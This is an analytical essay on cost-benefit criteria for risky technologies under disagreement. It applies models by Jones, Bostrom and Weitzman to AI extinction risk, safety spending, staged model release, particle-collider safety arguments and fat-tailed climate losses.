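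Repairing the flaws may matter more than counting them, because repairs reduce the potential harm from a later release. If repairs cut everyone's estimate of the external harm by a quarter, society's estimate would fall from 0.10 to 0.075. That is below the limit of 0.079, so full release would pass under every mixture. The developer and the regulator could then agree on the release while still disagreeing just as much about how likely the system was to be harmful. Economic models of staged release mostly omit this benefit because they treat the first stage as a source of information.

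Delay also had a downside that is not included in the two-period model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If so, the world would become more dangerous even without a general release, so the value of holding back could no longer be set at zero. The company was then adding about 150 organisations to the original group of roughly 50. It said it had not yet built the safeguards that a general release would need, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

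Even a spotless record among those 200 organisations would be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. The 3/*n* limit would still allow a rate of 1.5% per organisation. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such tools, and at that rate, 200,000 organisations would have 3,000 disasters. Anthropic also chose partners that had strong reasons to defend their software and made new ones meet its security requirements, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals would do with the same access.

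In October, Anthropic moved the project's members into a larger verification programme with three levels of access for security professionals. Access to Mythos 5.1, a later model of the same class, was still limited to a few vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. So far, the second stage has been access for a larger group of approved users, which falls between the regulator's two options in the decision model, general release and withdrawal.

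## Spending to reduce extinction risk: one calculation across many probabilities

A society can pay to reduce a risk instead of only deciding whether to accept it. The costs are ordinary, such as higher taxes, but the benefit depends on how likely the disaster was before the spending. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), applies the method that governments use for road safety to the risk that AI kills everyone. Its basic calculation gives no weight to future generations.

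### A price for a small chance of death

US agencies use a value of about $10 million per life when they assess safety rules. This figure is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of dying, not to avoid certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million in total and save one life on average.

Jones applies the same value to a 1% chance of extinction. Each American should be willing to pay 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to eliminate that risk, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum is large because it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over the 10 to 20 years before the disaster might happen, the payment comes to roughly 5–10% of income a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk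 was about 0.3%.

But $100,000 is the most a person should pay to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

### Jones's model

Jones imagines a typical person who spends a share *x* of income on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of several years, extinction happens with probability δ(*x*). The person chooses *x* to maximise

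*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*))β*V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the utility of consumption now, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Spending reduces the risk according to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*).

With no spending the risk is δ₀, and with unlimited spending it falls to (1 − φ)δ₀. How fast it falls depends on α, which Jones calculates from two easier quantities, ξ and *T*, as −*T* × ln(1 − ξ).

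| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Extinction risk with no spending | 1% |
| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 0.5 |
| *T* | Years of spending before the risk arrives | 10 |
| *V*/*u*′ | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 per year |
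| θ | How quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption rises | 2 |
| *W* | Value placed on future generations | 0 |

The figure of 180 is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of about $56,000 per person. The risk arrives after ten of the remaining 40 years have passed, which lowers the figure to 135, and discounting lowers it further to about 122.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in chances of survival. In the model this means

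*e*^(α*x*) = αφδ₀ × β*V*/*u*′(*c*).

At the baseline values, the solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The solution is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Halving the value of life has the same effect as halving the risk, because the formula multiplies the two.

The same condition gives the risk below which no spending is worthwhile. When *x* is zero, the left-hand side equals 1, so the first dollar is worth spending only if the right-hand side is larger than 1. At the baseline values α is 6.93, and the threshold is

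δ₀ = 1/(6.93 × 0.5 × 122) = 0.24%.

(Jones's rounded version of the condition gives 0.33%.)

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

These results are too high given their inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' income. It removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth 0.33% × 122, or about 0.4 years' income. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only 1.2 years' income, less than the recommended spending, which removes only a third of it.

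The discrepancy comes from the length of the period. In the March 2025 draft, ten years of spending reduce the risk ten times as fast as one year of spending would, but the draft counts the lost consumption in *u*(*c*) for only one year. Counting all ten years divides the right-hand side of the condition by ten and raises the threshold from 0.24% to 2.4%. Jones's baseline risk of 1% then justifies no spending. Spending 15.8% of GDP becomes the correct recommendation for a risk of 10%, and 8.3% for a risk of 5%.

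Spending on safety may still be worthwhile, because the threshold depends heavily on ξ, and ξ is a guess. At the baseline value of ξ, spending the first 1% of a year's GDP (roughly $290 billion in the United States) would remove only 0.7% of the removable risk. Research on a neglected problem could easily do better. If that spending were ten times as effective, the threshold would return to 0.24%.

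| Change from the baseline | Threshold in Jones's draft | Threshold counting ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 0.47% | 4.7% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| The first money is ten times as effective | 0.024% | 0.24% |
| Future people count, tripling the value at stake | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The break-even probability depends on value judgments about how much a life is worth and how much weight to give future people, so it can change even if beliefs about AI don't. Two people who both put the risk at 1% would disagree about spending if only one counted future people. Jones makes a modest allowance for future people, adding only as many as are alive today. Someone who counted every possible descendant would have a break-even probability close to zero.

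### Why the lowest estimate decides

A spending plan costs the same whatever the risk, but its benefit is proportional to the risk. So if everyone agrees about how well spending works, a plan beats doing nothing under every mixture of beliefs exactly when it does so under the lowest estimate of the risk. A release must instead pass the cost-benefit test under the highest estimate.

Suppose the stakeholders' estimates are 5% and 20%, and the threshold is 2.4%. The best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP at the lower estimate and 23.2% at the higher one. Under every mixture of the two estimates, spending 8.3% is better than spending less, and spending 23.2% is better than spending more. The criterion therefore limits spending to this range but does not choose among the levels within it.

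The criterion can't rule out spending nothing if even one sceptic's probability falls below the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Even if the whole risk fell within the next ten years, 0.12% would be below both versions of the baseline threshold.

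This seems too strict. An equal mixture of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which would justify spending 15.8% of GDP. Spending nothing is best only if the sceptics get more than about 89% of the weight. A planner who is confident that neither group deserves that much could exclude those mixtures from the set of reasonable beliefs and so justify some spending, but she would have to defend her limit on the weights.

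A fatalist can prevent a verdict just as a sceptic can. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but thinks no amount of money could remove more than 5% of that risk should also prefer to spend nothing. The planner therefore has to ask each stakeholder for two probabilities, the risk without the spending and the risk with it.

Jones deals with uncertainty by averaging over 10 million simulations that vary the risk (from 0% to 2%), the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best choice was to spend nothing, even though the model understates the cost. If every simulated combination counted as a reasonable belief, the criterion would not support any spending.

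### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

The spending model assumes that somebody will develop powerful AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked whether anyone should. He supposed that AI would raise the growth of consumption per person from 2% to 10% a year, but only after a one-time risk of killing everybody, and asked how large a risk would be worth taking.

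The answer depends mainly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer (θ plays the same role in the later paper). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, utility has a ceiling. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, the utility of a year of life is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become.

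Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow could therefore justify a risk of at most 1/7, or 14%, if the alternative were staying at today's level forever. But ordinary growth of 2% would bring half of that gain anyway, which lowers the cutoff to 7.1%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
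| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives make a greater difference than any amount of wealth when γ is 2 or 3. In the middle column of cutoffs, AI reduces the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. An extra year of life is worth about as much as the years before it, so the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the gain from living longer. Jones points out that extinction risk and ordinary mortality are measured in the same units, so people can trade one for the other directly.

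Growth of 10% is a generous assumption. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, forecasters and the public. Even if AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects GDP growth of 3.5% a year by 2050 and the median AI expert expects 5.3%, as reported in Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. If consumption per person grew at those rates, Jones's formula with γ at 2 would give cutoffs of about 2.1% and 3.4% instead of 4.9%. The two groups could then agree about the extinction risk and still reach different decisions, because they disagree about the benefits.

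Caring more about the distant future can move the cutoff in either direction. When Jones reduces the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys more that people value. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%. Because the model holds the birth rate fixed, longer lives make the population grow faster permanently, although Jones shows with a second example that large cutoffs don't depend on this. Few people who worry about future generations would accept a 91% chance of extinction, and many would reject the model's premise that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population.

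### Risky surgery for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes the argument about longer lives much further. He compares superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people who already exist.

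People today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching superintelligence with a risk *p* of killing everybody therefore increases life expectancy if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97.1%. If success would add only 20 years to the current 40, the limit is 33.3%.

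The limit of 97.1% assumes that the 1,400th year is worth as much as the next one. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 more years are worth about 18 today and 1,400 more years are worth about 33, so the largest acceptable risk falls to 44%. Bostrom concedes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and he includes versions of the model that account for this caution. In those versions, the best delays are longer, but substantial risks are still acceptable.

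Developers can also delay launch if safety research can reduce the risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than people die in the meantime. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), if the risk falls by a tenth each year and there is no discounting, an initial risk of 20% justifies a wait of about eight months, and an initial risk of 50% justifies 9.4 years. A 3% discount rate lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have built the system, when they can test it directly, so he often favours building it quickly and then pausing before releasing it widely.

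Even within this framework, people have conflicting interests. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer system, but a dying 80-year-old would not live to see it.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, come closer to the opposite conclusion. They compare a scenario in which AI takes over and makes humanity rich with several in which it takes over and humanity dies out, immediately or later. With realistic risk aversion, the planner in their model would often prefer not to develop such an AI unless the risk of extinction could be reduced to zero. This conclusion changes only if utility has no upper limit, whereas in Jones's model longer lives can also make large risks acceptable. Growiec and Prettner differ from Bostrom largely over how much a good outcome is worth, and better forecasts of the danger would not remove that disagreement.

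### How far the estimates differ

Most surveys ask about different outcomes and deadlines, so readers need to check the questions before comparing the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people in a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question had no deadline. Attendees of a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, which mainly reflects who attends such events.

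A 2022 forecasting tournament asked experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events, about extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* The tournament's estimates varied widely, with 5th and 95th percentiles of about one in a million and 37%, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

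*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Past accuracy doesn't show which side to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions. Those questions were about near-term events, so the results are limited evidence about who is right on extinction.

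The most recent panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026, considered a less extreme disaster in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. (An earlier wave of the panel had 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).)

| Pace of AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
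| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Jones's spending model uses an individual's risk of dying, so the median expert's estimates have to be converted before they can be used in it. A 5% chance of an event that kills between 10% and 100% of humanity means a personal risk of between 0.5% and 5%. The 2.4% threshold lies inside that range, so whether the forecast supports spending depends on how many deaths the experts had in mind.

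Estimates for smaller disasters are higher still. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, sharing the experts' reasoning between rounds. If companies and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. A million deaths is about 1 person in 8,000, so a 21.5% chance of that many deaths gives each person about a 1 in 37,000 risk of dying. Entering 21.5% as the extinction risk in Jones's model would therefore overstate the danger by a factor of thousands.

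The groups' ranking by level of concern can also change with the size of the disaster. Superforecasters were less worried than AI experts about extinction, but in the 2026 panel they gave an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage a 70% chance by 2050, compared with the experts' 62%. The public's answers about very small risks deserve particular caution. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a member of the team recalled their surprise at how strongly the wording affected answers in its public survey.

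Individual probability estimates span nearly the whole scale. Growiec and Prettner list the AI researchers Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. None of the cutoffs above would settle the decision for a planner who included all these estimates.

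### Which decisions have a verdict

With narrower groups, the criterion sometimes gives an answer. The table compares developing powerful AI with never developing it, for three pairs of estimates: the medians of superforecasters and AI experts, the two sides of the adversarial collaboration, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament.

| Assumptions about benefits and values | Cutoff | 0.38% and 3% | 0.12% and 20% | 0.0001% and 37% |
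|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 3 | 1.9% | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Jones, 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | Develop | No verdict | No verdict |
| Jones, γ = 2, half the death rate | 29.0% | Develop | Develop | No verdict |
| Bostrom, 3% discount rate | 44% | Develop | Develop | Develop |
| Bostrom, no discounting | 97.1% | Develop | Develop | Develop |

The criterion doesn't favor holding back in any row, because each pair includes an estimate below every cutoff. It would do so only under different values. For people who don't discount the future and expect no gain in life expectancy, Jones's cutoff falls towards zero, and holding back is better under any estimate noticeably above zero. The criterion doesn't determine which row to use, so somebody must first decide how much weight to give longer lives, greater wealth and future people.

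For the first pair, the verdict on safety spending is less settled than the verdict on development. If the entire risk fell within the next ten years, 0.38% and 3% would lie on either side of the 2.4% threshold, and the criterion would give no verdict. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, both groups' estimates for the next ten years would be below 0.4%, and at the baseline values the criterion would favour spending nothing over those ten years. It would favour some spending if initial spending were ten times as effective and all the risk came early. The verdict therefore depends as much on the timing of the risk and the productivity of safety research as on the total probability of extinction, and the surveys behind these estimates provide little information about timing or productivity.

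None of the cutoffs applies directly to the release of a single model. One model among many provides only part of the growth that Jones counts as the benefit. If it provides 1% of that growth, a cutoff of 4.9% for the whole technology becomes about 0.05% for that release. To apply this lower cutoff, the stakeholders would have to estimate how much that model adds to the risk of extinction, and none of these surveys collected such estimates.

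## Particle colliders and climate change: estimates of disasters never observed

Nobody has observed a human extinction, so the estimates in the spending debate rest on arguments rather than records of past cases. Physicists and climate economists have had the same problem, and their disputes show two ways that testing every mixture of beliefs can fail. The true probability may be higher than every stakeholder's estimate, or one stakeholder's belief may outweigh all the others.

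### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Particle accelerators bring particles close to the speed of light and smash them together. Some people feared that collisions at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State, or at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, could destroy the planet. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes three suggested mechanisms. A collision might produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth, create "strange matter" that turned ordinary matter into more of itself, or shift empty space into a lower energy state in which nothing could live.

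The usual reply is that cosmic rays cause similar collisions on the Moon and throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, and the Moon has survived them. A 1999 analysis used this argument to put the chance of a strange-matter disaster at RHIC below 2 in a billion per year. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 1 in a trillion per year. Physicists have published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main safety study, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰.

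These figures differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, but all of them are low enough to pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose the experiment is worth $10 billion, or 1,000 lives at $10 million each. The world had about 6.5 billion people when Ord and colleagues were writing, so the break-even probability is 1,000 in 6.5 billion, or about 1 in 6.5 million. Even 2 in a billion per year is only 1 in 50 million over ten years. Running the collider is therefore better under every mixture of these estimates, so it satisfies the belief-neutral criterion.

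### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues think that figures like these answer the wrong question. A safety report estimates the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The probability that matters for the decision is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

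Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument convincing, and gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, and puts the chance at one in a thousand. The sum is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Refining the calculation inside the report would hardly change it. At one in a million, the collider has an expected toll of 6,500 lives, so a planner who valued the experiment at 1,000 lives should not run it.

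A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The strange-matter analysis for RHIC needed about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere in the analysis. Physicists can also get the underlying model wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

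The RHIC argument did turn out to have a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. Nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so the planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Observers on a planet that had survived only by extraordinary luck would see much the same thing. But the repaired argument gave a lower risk than the original, so this example shows only that experts can miss a flaw, not that flaws tend to hide real dangers.

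The least supported number in the example is therefore the one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. People often give bad arguments for true conclusions, so a mistake in a proof that the Earth is safe doesn't imply a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will be destroyed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what this probability should be, but they argue that somebody has to defend a value for it. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1 in 6,500 for the collider to pass, and the safety report contains no argument for that.

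A flaw in a risk estimate could usually mean that the risk was overstated just as easily as understated, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall only slightly and can rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues respond to the worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out.

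They also apply the argument to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take the report at face value. The probability of disaster is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million. At these stakes, this weighted average narrowly favours running the collider. The decision changes if the corrected estimate of 10⁻⁶ gets more than about 15% of the weight.

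The LHC has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, but this does little to settle the question, because a machine with a one-in-a-million chance of causing one would almost always have the same record as a perfectly safe machine.

### Adding beliefs that nobody holds

Averaging probabilities below 2 in a billion cannot produce one in a million. If all the physicists rely on the same flawed argument, the true probability may lie outside every mixture of their beliefs, and the collider will still pass the criterion under all of them. Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but they let the planner add other beliefs to the set.

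The original pillow bet loses $50 under any probability, so adding beliefs doesn't change the verdict on it. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that something similar holds in economies where people only trade what they already have, since the criterion can still give verdicts there even if the planner admits every belief that gives each relevant state some chance of occurring. But whether the collider passes depends on the probability of disaster. If the planner adds one in a million to the set, running the collider is better under the physicists' estimates and worse under the new one, so approval is no longer unanimous and the criterion gives no verdict.

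I think it is better to replace the original estimates than to add to them. On Ord and colleagues' reasoning, the figure in a safety report was never anyone's full estimate of the risk, because it left out the chance of a mistake. Each stakeholder should therefore give three numbers: the risk if the argument is sound, the chance that it is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed. Suppose a physicist and a critic agree that the risk is one in a billion if the argument is sound, and that the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. The physicist puts the risk given a flaw at one in a million, for a total of about two in a billion, while the critic puts it at one in a thousand, for a total of about one in a million. This does not produce a verdict, but it shows that they disagree about the risk given a flaw.

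Better arguments can also narrow the range. The main LHC study gave three arguments that black holes would not be a danger: they would evaporate almost at once; any that didn't evaporate would keep an electric charge; and if stable, neutral black holes could swallow the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. If each argument had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all three would fail only one time in a million. But if there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that invalidated all three, such as an error in the physics they share, such a mistake would be 100 times as likely as three separate failures. Ord and colleagues considered the combined argument much stronger than any of its parts, but not conclusive.

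For AI, the correction is usually much smaller in proportion because the estimates are higher to begin with. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point in answer to "Pascal's mugging", the worry that anyone could block anything by alleging a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. The probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The correction can still change a decision when a safety case is weak. Suppose the company's 1% estimate assumes that its analysis of the safeguards is right. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong, and a 20% risk of catastrophe in that case, the full estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. That is above the 2.5% break-even point in the original example, so the company should agree with the regulator.

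### The dismal theorem

Climate economists have the opposite problem, in which one belief counts for too much. It comes from what the economist Martin Weitzman called the dismal theorem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked what a planner should believe about extreme warming after seeing only limited data. From the climate studies available in 2007, he roughly guessed that doubling greenhouse gases in the atmosphere would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these numbers "wildly uncertain" and built the theory around that uncertainty.

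Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the planner knows its average but not its spread. If the spread were known to be 1, the chance of landing more than 5 units below the average would be about 1 in 3.5 million. But if the planner has to estimate the spread from five past observations, and they suggest a spread of 1, the true spread might still be 2 or 3, which would make such an outcome much more likely. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-*t* distribution.

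| Distance below the average | Spread known to be 1 | Spread estimated from five observations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 490 |
| 10 units | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 12,000 |

More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the tail of a normal distribution, because small samples leave out rare extremes. The tail remains fat, meaning that the probability of a loss falls so slowly as its size grows that extreme losses can dominate the average.

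In Weitzman's model, the uncertain quantity is the logarithm of future consumption, so each unit below the average divides consumption by about 2.7. He combines this with the standard utility function that Jones also uses, in which an extra dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people get poorer. If risk aversion is 2, the value of an extra dollar is 1/*C*², where *C* is consumption. With five observations, going from 20 units below the average to 40 makes an outcome about 64 times less likely, but it makes an extra dollar about 10¹⁷ times more valuable. Because the value of a dollar keeps rising faster than the likelihood falls, the expected value of an extra dollar in the future is infinite, and so is the expected loss of utility. Taken literally, the model implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk slightly.

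Weitzman did not take the infinite result literally. He made it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies, and linking that minimum to a number λ, which serves as a value of life for civilisation as a whole. The answer then depends on λ. If λ is 1,000 times yearly consumption and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%, he calculates that society should be willing to give up 83% of its consumption to avoid the catastrophe. By the same formula, a λ of 100 times yearly consumption, which is roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, gives 33%. Nobody knows how to measure λ for a civilisation, and Weitzman thought the best one could hope for was an estimate within about a factor of ten.

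### One fat tail in a mixture

The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the stakeholders' expected losses. If one stakeholder has weight *w* and an infinite expected loss, and the others have an average expected loss of *K*, the mixture gives

(1 − *w*) × *K* + *w* × ∞,

which is infinite for every *w* above zero. It makes no difference whether the weight is 50% or one in a trillion. The others' beliefs count only when *w* is exactly zero.

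If holding back has a finite expected loss and everyone else favours release, the criterion formally gives no verdict, because it includes mixtures that give the worried stakeholder no weight. But a planner who gives every stakeholder even a little weight must hold back. If holding back also has an infinite expected loss, say because a rival would release a similar system anyway, the difference between the two expected losses is undefined, so the calculation gives no answer.

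Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Each limit was the level of warming that the study gave a 5% chance of exceeding. The source table listed one limit as infinity because that study's method set no meaningful upper bound. Weitzman replaced it with 8.2°C, a figure from elsewhere in the same report, and got an average of 7°C. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that the original entry would have made the average infinite, whatever the other 21 studies had found.

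Nordhaus objects to averaging the limits at all. In his example, one group of researchers has 10 observations and another has 10,000. Averaging their upper limits for an unknown quantity gives 0.36, while pooling all 10,010 observations gives 0.02. Stakeholders would also do well to pool their evidence, because a fat tail may mean only that someone has seen very little data, in which case sharing evidence would make it thinner.

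### How much depends on the cap

A cap on losses makes every expected value finite, but the cap alone may then determine the answer. Suppose an incident costs *x* billion dollars, where *x* is at least 1 and has the density 0.5*x*^(−1.5). With no upper limit, the chance that the cost exceeds *x* is 1/√*x*, and the average is infinite. Now suppose the cost cannot exceed *M* billion dollars. The integral of *x* times the density from 1 to *M* is √*M* − 1. The probabilities up to *M* add up to only 1 − 1/√*M*, and dividing by that total to make them sum to 1 gives an average of exactly √*M*.

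Suppose a release is worth $10 billion. The company expects a loss of $4 billion. A critic is sure that there will be one incident and uses this distribution for its cost, which gives an expected loss of $√*M* billion. In a weighted average of the two expected losses, releasing is better than not releasing as long as the critic's weight is below 6/(√*M* − 4).

| Largest possible loss | Median loss | Average loss | Critic's weight at which release stops being better |
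|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $3.3 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $3.9 billion | $100 billion | 6.3% |
| $1,000 trillion | $4.0 billion | $1,000 billion | 0.6% |
| $100,000 trillion | $4.0 billion | $10,000 billion | 0.06% |

The typical incident is almost the same in every row, so nobody could tell from a record of ordinary incidents which cap was right. Yet the cap determines whether stopping the release requires giving the critic most of the weight or almost none. This was Weitzman's answer to people who proposed bounding the losses. A bound replaces infinity with a very large number that depends on an assumption nobody can check.

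### Three replies

Nordhaus mainly objects that the theorem needs strong assumptions about both the tail and the utility function. Under Weitzman's utility function, it would be worth paying $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that had a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance of hitting the Earth. Nordhaus finds this absurd, and notes that societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive.

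He also looked for fat tails in economic history. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. The chance of a deeper fall declined roughly as a power of its depth, with an exponent between 3.7 and 4.5. Nordhaus concludes that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than people normally show. But his formula requires the exponent of the probability density, and he estimated the exponent of the cumulative probability, which is larger by one, so the correct threshold is 3. For the very worst declines, his estimates are about 2.3, so the theorem narrowly fails if risk aversion is 2 and applies if it is 3, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure of either. The sample contains civil wars and oil shocks but no global catastrophe,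 so using it to estimate the risk of one means extrapolating far beyond the data, which is what Weitzman warned about.

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be fat but disputes the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, because zero consumption usually means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad. He compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 20°C is 1.7% with the fat tail and 0.0045% with the thin one. In his simple model, warming of *T* degrees divides consumption by 1 + *T*. The table uses his assumptions, with risk aversion of 2, and varies the point at which an extra dollar stops becoming more valuable.

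| An extra dollar stops gaining value at | Its expected value, thin tail | Its expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8°C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the cap is low enough, the thin tail gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, so a planner can't tell how much to spend just from knowing that a tail is fat. But the table also supports Weitzman, because the fat-tailed answer keeps growing as the cap rises, while the thin-tailed one levels off.

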